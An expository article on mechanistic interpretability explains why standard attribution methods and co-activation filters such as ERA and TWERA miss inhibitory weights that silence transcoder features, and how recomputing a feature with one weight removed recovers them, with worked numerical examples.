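# Counterfactual ablation of inhibitory weights in transformer attribution

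## How transformer components excite and suppress one another

Counterfactual ablation of inhibitory weights measures how strongly one part of a transformer holds another part back. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and the technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out step by step how such a network turns its input into its output. Much of the field's work is attribution, which means scoring each connection in the network for its share in a result. The usual methods easily score a connection that switches something on, but they often give zero to one that keeps something off, because they count only what is active. Counterfactual ablation instead removes the connection's contribution, recomputes what the affected part would have done, and scores the difference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) used it to study a single-layer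 language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

### The residual stream and what the layers add to it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Each layer then computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

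A standard layer has two stages, attention and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write them as two additions to the vector $x$ at one position:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. Nothing in this scheme overwrites anything. If one component has put something into the stream, another can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that do this routinely: some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so that they may subtract whatever they detect.

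Each attention head moves information between positions using two separate calculations. The QK ("query" and "key") part determines where the head attends. It combines the vector at the current position with the vector at each position up to and including it, producing one attention score per pair. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive shares that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The OV ("output" and "value") part determines what the head carries over from the positions it attends to. A negative weight in the OV part subtracts from something downstream, while one in the QK part lowers the score of one position and so raises the shares of all the others.

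Keeping the two calculations separate has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues illustrate with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". A single head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Unless another component lowers the probability of these unwanted phrases, the error reaches the output.

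After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every path through the model, and some of those terms are negative.

### Features, transcoders and thresholds

The MLP stage is harder to break into interpretable parts. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get its neurons' activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a connection between two neurons may mean little to a person. Researchers therefore train a second network to find features, which are learned units that are each meant to represent one concept and be active on few inputs.

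A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a large number of features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, plus a bias. A threshold function turns the pre-activation into the activation, and the transcoder adds the decoder vector, scaled by the activation, to its output. During training, Dunefsky and colleagues penalize both the error in the reproduced output and the total amount of activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. In a blind test, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder, an older kind of network that only reconstructs activations.

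Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the design to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can add to the output of their own MLP layer and every later one. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with the largest of these transcoders, the model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts and a different one on the rest, which is a good result for so drastic a replacement.

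In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features in late layers are close copies of single MLP neurons. These copies often account for at least half of all feature activity in those layers. The remaining features vary more between training runs and match the MLP's computation less well. A connection between two features that reappear in every training run is therefore better evidence about the underlying model than a connection between features that another run would replace. Transcoders still had an advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself, while the figure for neurons was close to zero.

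The threshold function matters most for suppression. Many recent transcoders use JumpReLU, which has a threshold $\theta$ for each feature:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature outputs its pre-activation if that value is above the feature's threshold, and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, for example, a pre-activation of 1.1 gives an output of 1.1, and a pre-activation of 0.9 gives zero. A pre-activation exactly at the threshold also gives zero under the convention in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

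The older function, ReLU, sets only negative inputs to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that when a concept is absent, the pre-activation of its feature tends to be low but not always negative, so ReLU lets through many small false activations. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks every genuine activation by the same amount. JumpReLU separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. However, it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the pre-activation that crosses the threshold $\theta$ changes the output by at least $\theta$.

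### Virtual weights and the three effects of a negative one

Two features in different layers interact through the residual stream, with no direct connection in the model's code. The earlier feature adds its decoder vector to the stream, and the later feature takes its input from it. Both steps are linear, so they can be multiplied into a single fixed number. Elhage and colleagues call the result a virtual weight, and define it for whole layers as the product of a later layer's input matrix and an earlier layer's output matrix, $W_I^{2} W_O^{1}$. For a pair of ordinary transcoder features, this is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

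Tokens and logits also have virtual weights. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix gives the direct effect of each current token on each possible next token. A large entry may link "Barack" to "Obama". Multiplying the embeddings by a feature's encoder vector shows which tokens excite the feature. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" near the top of the list, all endings of European surnames.

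A virtual weight is the same on every input. Its contribution on a particular input is the source's activation times the weight, $s \times w$, which is zero when the source is inactive. The target's pre-activation is the sum of these contributions, including those that arrive through attention, plus the bias. An inhibitory weight is negative ($w < 0$). Since activations are never negative, it lowers the target's pre-activation whenever its source is active.

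Take a feature with a threshold of 1, no bias, and three sources. Their activations are 2, 1 and 3, and their weights are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. The pre-activation is

$$2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.4 + 3 \times (-0.2) = 1.8 + 0.4 - 0.6 = 1.6$$

which exceeds the threshold, so the feature's output is 1.6. Without the inhibitory weight it would have been 2.2. Now let the first source weaken from 2 to 1 and then to 0 while everything else stays the same:

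| First source | Positive contributions | Inhibitory contribution | Pre-activation | Output | Output without the inhibitory weight | What the weight does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | dampens an active feature |
| 1 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 | silences a feature that would have fired |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | pushes down a feature that was off anyway |

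The contribution is −0.6 in every row. It reduces the output by 0.6 when the feature stays active, by 1.3 when the weight silences the feature, and by nothing when the feature would have been off anyway. The amount of suppression therefore can't be determined from the weight and its contribution without also knowing how far the feature was from its threshold.

Turner and colleagues describe a feature of their small model that shows why suppression is useful. The feature fires strongly on newline tokens in code. It receives about as much excitation through attention on other whitespace tokens as on newlines, but strongly negative weights from the whitespace tokens themselves suppress it on most of them.

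A large negative weight may also do nothing of interest. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so almost any two features have some virtual weight between them, whether or not it serves a function. Ameisen and colleagues found large virtual weights between features that are never active together. If the source of a negative weight is active only in French text and the target would fire only in Arabic text, the weight belongs in the bottom row of the table on every input.

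### Attribution, ablation and two meanings of "counterfactual"

Linearized attribution scores a weight by its contribution $s \times w$ if the target is active, and holds every threshold and attention pattern fixed at its state on the prompt. Holding attention fixed goes back to a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which an attention-only model is run once to record its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns in place of freshly computed ones. On the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so they can be divided unambiguously into separate contributions. Ameisen and colleagues apply the same treatment to models with MLPs, using transcoder features to bridge the MLP's nonlinearity. The scores of all the inputs to an active feature then add up exactly to its pre-activation. For the top row of the table the scores are 1.8, 0.4 and −0.6, which fairly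 describes what happened. In the other two rows every score is zero, although in one of them the inhibitory weight decided the outcome.

Ablation means removing part of a model and observing what changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure a component's importance as the gap in performance between the full model and the model with that component disabled. Disabling a component usually requires a replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists common choices, including zero, the component's average, its value on another input, and a constant chosen to reduce performance the least, and points out that zero is arbitrary for many components. This objection is weaker for transcoder features, because they are zero on most inputs.

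Ablating a single virtual weight is more precise than ablating a component, because it subtracts $s \times w$ from one target while the source still acts on everything else. Turner and colleagues note that no edit to the model's actual parameters could do this, since each virtual weight is a product of matrices that many other virtual weights share. The experimenter must instead ablate the weight in an expanded copy of the model, where every virtual weight has its own entry.

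The word "counterfactual" has two uses in this literature. Turner and colleagues use it for a recomputation within one prompt, which is the sense that concerns inhibitory weights. They subtract the weight's contribution from the pre-activation, pass the result through JumpReLU, and compare the new output with the old. The table's two output columns show this comparison.

In counterfactual ablation, as Li and Janson describe it, the experimenter runs the model on an altered input that keeps most of the original but lacks the information relevant to the task, records a component's activation, and inserts it into the run on the original input. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives away an apple, and the model has to name the recipient. The altered prompt changes only the names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, call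 this procedure by its more popular name, activation patching, but add that the name also covers zeroing a component or adding noise to it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as a type of ablation, while acknowledging that "ablation" normally suggests deletion.

Substituting a component's value from another prompt has the advantage that the model does produce that value on some input, whereas a zero or noise might put later layers in a state they never otherwise enter. Li and Janson object that someone has to invent a suitable altered prompt for every task, and that some tasks may have none.

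Patching can also miss suppression. Suppose a feature is active on any personal name and suppresses another feature. Replacing Mary and John with two other names leaves the first feature about as active as before, so patching it changes almost nothing and doesn't reveal the suppression. Subtracting the inhibitory weight's contribution does reveal it, without requiring a second prompt.

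## Why standard attribution overlooks suppression

### A zero derivative below the threshold

Linearized attribution belongs to a family of methods that multiply a source's activation by the target's sensitivity to it. Dunefsky and colleagues give the general form under its usual name, input times gradient:

$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}$$

Here $s$ is the source's activation and $f$ is the target's output. For two features joined by a virtual weight $w$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $s$ is $w$ times the slope of the target's threshold function. JumpReLU has a slope of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the score is $s\,w$ for an active target and 0 for an inactive one.

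Dunefsky and colleagues assume that the target feature is active when they derive their score for a pair of transcoder features, so they can leave the ReLU out of the algebra. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching with less compute, also depends on the ReLU's derivative and therefore gives zero for an inactive feature.

In the previous section's example, an inhibitory weight of −0.2 kept a feature's pre-activation at 0.7, below its threshold of 1. If the weight's source weakens slightly, from 3 to 2.9, the pre-activation rises to 0.72 and the output is still zero. The derivative is therefore zero, and so is the score. But if the source weakens to 1.4, the pre-activation reaches 1.02 and the output jumps from 0 to 1.02. The derivative doesn't reflect this jump because it measures only the effect of very small changes, which are not enough to bring the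 pre-activation to the threshold.

The problem gets worse as the inhibition gets stronger. Suppose the same feature receives 2.2 of excitation, and vary only the size of the inhibitory contribution:

| Inhibitory contribution | Pre-activation | Output | Linearized score | Fall in output due to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| −1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| −1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
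| −3.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Standard attribution scores an inhibitory weight exactly right when the weight only dampens its target feature. Once the weight is strong enough to silence the feature, its effect doubles but its score drops to zero, because the method only scores weights whose targets are active. Excitatory weights don't have this problem, since a target they switch on is active and the method then scores them.

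Excitatory scores can still be wrong near the threshold. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that the linearized estimate may overstate them. In the first row of the table, suppose one source supplies 1.8 of the 2.2 units of excitation. Its score is 1.8, but removing it would lower the pre-activation to −0.2 and the output from 1.6 to 0, a fall of only 1.6. With JumpReLU, the score can also be too low. If a feature has a pre-activation of 1.1 and one source contributes 0.3 of it, removing that source can silence the feature and lower the output by 1.1, although the source's score is only 0.3. In both cases the score is the wrong size but the connection stays in the ranking, whereas a silencing weight with a score of zero drops out altogether.

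### Interference weights and the attempt to filter them out

An attribution of zero on one input would matter less if the virtual weights could be trusted, because a large negative weight is visible in the weight matrix whether or not its target ever fires. But some virtual weights are interference weights, which Turner and colleagues define as connections between interpretable parts of the model, passing through the low-dimensional residual stream, that are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. In their small model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" straight to the output raises the logit of "utions". That continuation never occurs in the training text, so the weight worsens any prediction it affects.

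Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show how such weights arise. Their simplest network has 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, and must reproduce them after squeezing them through 20 dimensions:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $W^{\top}W$, a 100-by-100 matrix. Ideally each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to every other feature with a weight of 0. But a matrix built through 20 dimensions can't equal the identity matrix, so the network ends up with thousands of nonzero interference weights that serve no purpose. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

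One way to identify interference weights is to compare each observed weight with the weight that an ideal, uncompressed network would have. Another is to ablate the weight and measure the change in the loss, which is the network's prediction error. Both require a lot of computation. A model with tens of millions of features has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs, and the second test requires a separate ablation for each. Discarding small weights is not enough either, because in a toy network with 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlap in size.

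This is why researchers turned to cheap statistics about which features are active together. If two features never fire on the same token, the reasoning goes, the weight between them never does anything, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores of this kind. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, originates in the transcoder work of Dunefsky and colleagues. It is the average of the linearized attribution over a dataset:

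$$\text{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(t > 0)\, s\big]\, w$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the activations of the source and the target, $w$ is the virtual weight, and $\mathbf{1}(t>0)$ equals 1 when the target is active and 0 when it is silent. The weight is constant, so it comes out of the average. What remains inside is the source's activation, counted only on tokens where the target also fires.

ERA gives a barely active target as much say as a strongly active one. Since weak activations often mix several concepts, Ameisen and colleagues weight each token by the target's activation instead, and call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

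$$\text{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,t\,s\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,t\,]}\; w$$

Both scores cover only the direct route through the residual stream at a single token position. They leave out anything that reaches the target through attention.

The filter works fairly well for excitation. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. When they sorted by TWERA instead, many of the unrelated features disappeared, while a second game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee remained. However, some extremely small virtual weights received large TWERA values, because the score depends heavily on how often two features fire together. Sorting by TWERA therefore reorders the remaining weights as well as removing large, unused ones.

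Olah and colleagues tested both kinds of average against the loss in a toy network. They counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then checked how well four scores that take little compute picked out the real weights. The scores were the weight's size, its expected attribution, its target-weighted attribution, and how often it had any effect. They looked much more promising when judged by the share of the loss benefit they captured than by the number of real weights they found, because many of the real weights they missed mattered little. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the informal note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The circuits that these toy networks had to imitate contained only zero and positive weights, so the comparison included no connections meant to be inhibitory.

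### A silencing weight across 100 contexts

In one example, a source feature fires in 50 of 100 contexts, always with an activation of 3. The target has a threshold of 1 and receives 2.2 of excitation in all 100. If the weight between them is −0.2, the source lowers the target's output from 2.2 to 1.6 in the 50 contexts where the source fires. If the weight is −0.5, the source subtracts 1.5, which leaves the pre-activation at 0.7, below the threshold. The target then fires only in the 50 contexts where the source is off.

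| Weight | Target's output when the source fires | Contexts in which both fire | ERA | TWERA | Fall in the target's mean activation due to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.6 | 50 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

ERA is exactly right for the mild weight. The source's activation, counted only where both it and the target fire and averaged over all 100 contexts, is 50 × 3 / 100 = 1.5. Multiplying by the weight gives 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3, and the weight does lower the target's mean activation by 0.3. For the two stronger weights, the source and target never fire together, so the factor that multiplies the weight is zero in both formulas. The scores would be zero whether the weight was −5 or −500. Yet without the weight, the target would fire in all 100 contexts and its mean activation would double, from 1.1 to 2.2.

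Averaging over more data doesn't fix this, because each additional context adds another zero. The problem also remains when the silencing is incomplete. Suppose that in one of the source's 50 contexts the target receives 3.5 of excitation instead of 2.2, enough to fire despite the weight of −0.5. Then ERA is 0.03 × (−0.5) = −0.015, and TWERA is about −0.027. The weight lowers the target's mean activation by 1.09, about 70 times the magnitude of ERA. Ranking by ERA would place it below a connection that lowers the activation of a usually active feature by a few hundredths.

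In a variant of the original 100 contexts, the weight is still −0.5, but the target receives its 2.2 of excitation only in the 50 contexts where the source is off. The weight is now interference, like the one between French and Arabic features in the previous section, and removing it changes nothing. The activations are identical to those in the silencing case, with the source at 3 and the target at 0 in half of the contexts, and the source at 0 and the target at 2.2 in the rest. No score computed only from the two features' activations and the weight between them can therefore distinguish the two cases. The cases differ in the target's pre-activation while it is silent, which ERA and TWERA do not use. This pre-activation is 0.7 in the silencing case and −1.5 in the interference case.

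Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA "does not handle inhibition well", and that the same is true of attribution in general. They say that any strategy for analyzing a whole model's weights that removes interference by looking at which features occur together will miss important inhibitory weights, where one feature consistently prevents another from firing. They compare this with a problem in their graphs for single prompts, which by default show only active features.

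It is hard to estimate how many inhibitory weights a filter of this kind discards. For 1,000 features of the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues collected all the virtual weights in and out and checked, over about 150 million tokens, which pairs of features were ever active together. Large negative weights were one difference between the full set of weights and the weights of pairs that had fired together. This did not surprise them, because a strong enough negative weight might keep its target from ever firing while its source is active. They therefore qualify their description of pairs that never fire together as "unused", since a negative weight may be what keeps them apart. However, many of the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, also joined features that never fired together, and inhibition can't explain those. Some of the unused negative weights are presumably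 interference as well, but the activation record can't be used to tell them from the weights that suppress their targets.

The toy networks show the same ambiguity. In one of them, Olah and colleagues split 200 features into two equal sets and activated features from only one set at a time. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them and included very large negative values. There are at least two possible reasons. A negative weight could keep the features of the absent set from firing by mistake, which would be useful. It could also be a harmless by-product of compression, since with ReLU, pushing an absent feature further below zero does not increase the loss. ERA and TWERA would set all of these weights to zero, whatever their cause.

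A later comparison does not settle whether the omission matters in practice. Turner and colleagues treat ERA and TWERA as stand-ins for effectiveness, their estimate of how far a weight changes the model's output probabilities. They found that effectiveness and expected attribution give quite similar results, and they advise readers not to make much of the change of metric. But the expected attribution they compared already used the counterfactual recomputation for weights that target features, unlike the original ERA. Because both scores included this correction, their agreement is no evidence that the original formula would have ranked silencing weights properly.

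Ameisen and colleagues also describe restricting the analysis to features that are active in a narrow domain, which reduces interference without penalizing silencing. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they kept the features that fired on at least 10 of 10,000 problems and found that most of the connections among them made sense. This rule applies to each feature separately, so it keeps a source and a target even if they fire on different problems, along with the negative weight between them. However, the researcher has to choose a domain in advance, and interference between features inside it remains.

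### Negative weights in a linear model

So far the failures have all involved both a negative weight and a threshold, and either could be the cause. One way to separate them is to look at a model with many negative weights and no nonlinear function between those weights and the score.

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, provide such a model. A Backpack is a language model designed so that its predictions split exactly into contributions from individual words. It stores a fixed set of vectors for each word, called sense vectors, which may come to represent different meanings. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the context:

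$$o_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{j \le i} A^{\ell}_{ij}\, C(x_j)_{\ell}, \qquad \text{logits}_i = o_i E^{\top}$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is the sense vector number $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, $A^{\ell}_{ij}$ is its weight in the prediction at position $i$, and $E$ is the embedding matrix. In the original design the weights come from a softmax and can't be negative, so the context can ignore a sense but can't oppose it. Skianis and colleagues replace the softmax with a difference of two:

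$$A^{\ell} = \text{softmax}_1 - \lambda_{\ell}\, \text{softmax}_2$$

where the model learns the factor $\lambda_\ell$ for each sense. The second softmax can now push a weight below zero. In a sentence about finance, for example, the weight of the river sense of "bank" falls to −0.50, compared with −0.10 in a sentence about a river.

The model uses this ability heavily. In the main version, which has about 70 million parameters, negative weights make up 45% of the total weight mass (the sum of the weights' absolute values). The negative share for individual senses ranges from 26% to 61%, so inhibition is spread across all the senses. When Skianis and colleagues removed the subtraction from the trained model, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 23.5 to 350. This increase overstates the benefit of inhibition, because a model trained without it from the start reaches 24.6,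 but it does show that the trained model can't function without its negative weights.

To test attribution, they chose 300 positions in the text and, at each one, the ten pairs of sense and position with the largest attributed contributions to the logit of the correct token. They removed these pairs one at a time and compared the actual change in the logit with the attributed one. They ran the same test on versions of the model in which a small MLP processes the sum of the sense vectors before it reaches the logits. The results for weights with and without negative values were as follows:

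| Weights | Path from senses to logits | Rank correlation between attribution and removal | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative (softmax) | Linear | 1.000 | about 0.000001 |
| 45% negative (differential) | Linear | 1.000 | about 0.000001 |
| Never negative (softmax) | With MLP | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Positive and negative (differential) | With MLP | 0.82 | 0.44 |

On the linear path, attribution and removal agree to numerical precision whether or not the model has negative weights. Three other linear rules for computing the weights, two of which also allow negative values, gave the same result. When the path passes through an MLP, the typical contribution is off by almost half, and the error is slightly larger in the model without negative weights. The mismatch therefore comes from the nonlinearity, not from negative weights themselves.

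The perfect scores follow from algebra. If a logit is a sum, removing one term changes it by exactly that term, whether the term is positive or negative. The softmaxes that produce the weights don't affect this, because removing a pair sets its weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The agreement holds only for the logits. Converting them to probabilities takes another softmax, which can itself hide an effect.

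The result is encouraging for language model design, since adding the MLP improved the differential model's perplexity only from 23.52 to 23.09. Ordinary transformers don't have this option, because they apply nonlinear functions in every layer. The figures of 0.77 and 0.82 also can't be used to estimate how often attribution misses suppression in those models. Skianis and colleagues tested only the contributions that attribution ranked highest. In a transcoder, the weights that silence a feature have scores at or near zero, so a test of only the top-ranked contributions would miss them.

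## Recomputing a feature with one weight removed

The pre-activation of a silent feature shows how far the feature was from firing. Turner and colleagues use this number to work out what the feature would have output without a given weight, and they score the weight by the difference:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - s\,w)$$

Here $f$ is the feature's output on one token, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is its pre-activation including the bias, $s$ is the source's activation, and $w$ is the virtual weight between them.

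### The calculation in four steps

1. Run the model once and record the source's activation, the feature's pre-activation and the feature's output.
2. Subtract the weight's contribution, $s\,w$, from the pre-activation, and leave every other input at its recorded value. An inhibitory weight has a negative contribution, so subtracting it raises the pre-activation.
3. Apply JumpReLU to the new pre-activation, with the same threshold as before.
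4. Subtract the result from the recorded output.

The difference $\Delta f$ is the part of the feature's output that depends on the weight. A negative $\Delta f$ means the weight lowered the output, and a positive $\Delta f$ means the weight raised it. Source activations are never negative, and JumpReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so $\Delta f$ is either zero or has the same sign as the weight.

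The formula distinguishes the two cases that ERA and TWERA could not. In both, a weight contributed −1.5 to a silent feature with a threshold of 1. If the weight was silencing the feature, removing it raises the pre-activation from 0.7 to 2.2, so $\Delta f$ is −2.2. If the weight was interference, removing it raises the pre-activation only from −1.5 to 0, which is still below the threshold, so $\Delta f$ is 0.

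The recomputed feature belongs to the transcoder, which only approximates the model's MLP. Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's error back to the logits as a fixed correction on each token and don't attribute it to any weight. The original MLP might respond somewhat differently to the same change in its input, and $\Delta f$ would not show this.

### Five cases

The cases below all have a threshold of 1 and a source activation of 1, so each weight equals its contribution. Each arrow points from the value with the weight to the value without it.

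| What the weight does | Weight | Pre-activation | Output | $\Delta f$ | Linearized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silences the feature | −2 | 0.4 → 2.4 | 0 → 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Dampens an active feature | −2 | 1.5 → 3.5 | 1.5 → 3.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Supplies more than the whole pre-activation | +2 | 1.5 → −0.5 | 1.5 → 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Lifts the feature just over its threshold | +0.3 | 1.2 → 0.9 | 1.2 → 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
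| Pushes down a feature that was off anyway | −2 | −3 → −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

The silencing weight gets a score of −2.4, where the linearized method gives it zero. The score is larger in magnitude than the weight's contribution of −2 because a feature that crosses its threshold outputs its entire pre-activation, including the 0.4 it already had. If the pre-activation had been −0.5, removing the weight would have raised it to 1.5, and the score would have been −1.5, smaller in magnitude than the contribution. The magnitude of a silencing weight's score is never less than the threshold, because a JumpReLU feature outputs at least its threshold whenever it fires.

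For the dampening weight the two methods agree, because removing it only pushes the feature further above its threshold, where JumpReLU is linear.

Near the threshold, linearized scores can be too high or too low, and the two excitatory weights show both errors. The score is too high for the weight of +2, because the output can't fall below zero, and four times too low for the weight of +0.3, on which the entire output depends.

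The linearized score is too high if the pre-activation left after removing the weight is negative, and too low if it lies between zero and the threshold. Turner and colleagues mention only the overestimate. An ordinary ReLU feature has a threshold of zero, which eliminates the second case, so the linearized score of an excitatory weight can be too high but not too low.

The weight that pushes down an inactive feature scores zero under both methods. The recomputation gives zero because the feature is 4 below its threshold and the weight accounts for only 2 of that. This score measures the effect of removing that weight alone, and it would still be zero if a second inhibitory weight were also holding the feature down.

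All possible outcomes fit into one expression:

$$\Delta f = \begin{cases} s\,w & \text{if the feature is active with and without the weight} \\ f_{\text{pre}} & \text{if it is active only with the weight} \\ -(f_{\text{pre}} - s\,w) & \text{if it is active only without the weight} \\ 0 & \text{if it is silent either way} \end{cases}$$

The score jumps at the boundary between cases. With a weight of −2 and a pre-activation of −1, removal brings the feature exactly to its threshold and the score is 0. With a pre-activation of −0.99, the score is −1.01. A score from a single token near this boundary is therefore unreliable, because a slightly different learned threshold would change it completely. Averaging over many tokens smooths out the jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rely on the same effect when they train JumpReLU features. The loss on one input gives no gradient for the threshold,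 but the expected loss over many inputs varies smoothly with it.

Linearized scores add up to the pre-activation of an active feature, but scores from recomputation need not. Suppose four sources each contribute 0.3 to a pre-activation of 1.2, and removing any one of them silences the feature. Each source then has a $\Delta f$ of 1.2, and the four scores add up to 4.8, although the feature's output is only 1.2. Counterfactual scores can therefore be used to rank weights, but not to divide the output among them.

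### Integrating the gradient instead

Attribution research has an older remedy for zero gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

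Here $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the path covered so far. The gradient can be nonzero along the path even if it is zero at the end.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates how plain gradients fail with an example that happens to involve a silencing weight. The function is $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. It contains a unit with a bias of 1 that receives $x$ through a weight of −1. At $x = 2$ the unit's pre-activation is −1, so the unit outputs 0 and the gradient of $F$ is zero, even though $F$ has risen from 0 at the baseline to 1. Along the path from baseline to input, the gradient is 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and zero after that, so it averages one half. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which matches the change in output.

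To score one virtual weight this way, start from the pre-activation without the weight and bring in its contribution gradually:

$$\text{IG}(w) = s\,w \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\big(f_{\text{pre}} - s\,w + \alpha\, s\,w > \theta\big)\, d\alpha$$

The indicator is JumpReLU's slope. For the silencing weight in the table, the pre-activation falls from 2.4 to 0.4 along the path. The first 1.4 of that drop is above the threshold and the last 0.6 is below it. The integrated gradient is therefore −1.4, but the output falls by 2.4.

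The missing 1 is the jump at the threshold. JumpReLU is the sum of a ramp and a step:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - \theta) + \theta \cdot \mathbf{1}(x > \theta)$$

Integrating the slope of JumpReLU recovers the ramp but misses the step, because the step happens at a single point and doesn't affect the slope on either side. Ordinary ReLU has no step, so the method is exact for it. Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that their attributions add up to the change in output requires the function to be continuous everywhere, which JumpReLU is not. They note that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling meet this condition.

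The integrated gradient omits exactly $\theta$ at each crossing of the threshold, for excitatory weights as well. The weight that supplies more than the whole pre-activation gets 0.5 instead of 1.5. The weight that lifts its feature just over the threshold gets 0.2 instead of 1.2, which is further off than the linearized score of 0.3. In trained features, the size of this error may depend on depth. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the thresholds in Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and in the 2B model they seem to rise from layer to layer.

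The integral can be repaired by including the derivative of the step, which is a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with a finite area. Rajamanoharan and colleagues approximate such spikes with narrow rectangles during training. Adding a spike of area $\theta$ to the path would change −1.4 to −2.4. For a single weight, though, the formula for $\Delta f$ gives the difference between the two outputs more directly, with one extra evaluation of JumpReLU. Integrated gradients are more useful for dividing a change among many inputs, which $\Delta f$ can't do.

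Some paths stay entirely within the flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that integrated gradients, like plain gradients, can then assign zero to an input that clearly affects the output in a nearby region. This happens with the weight in the last row of the table, whose path runs from −1 to −3. Zero is the correct effect of removing that weight, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature could never respond to its inputs.

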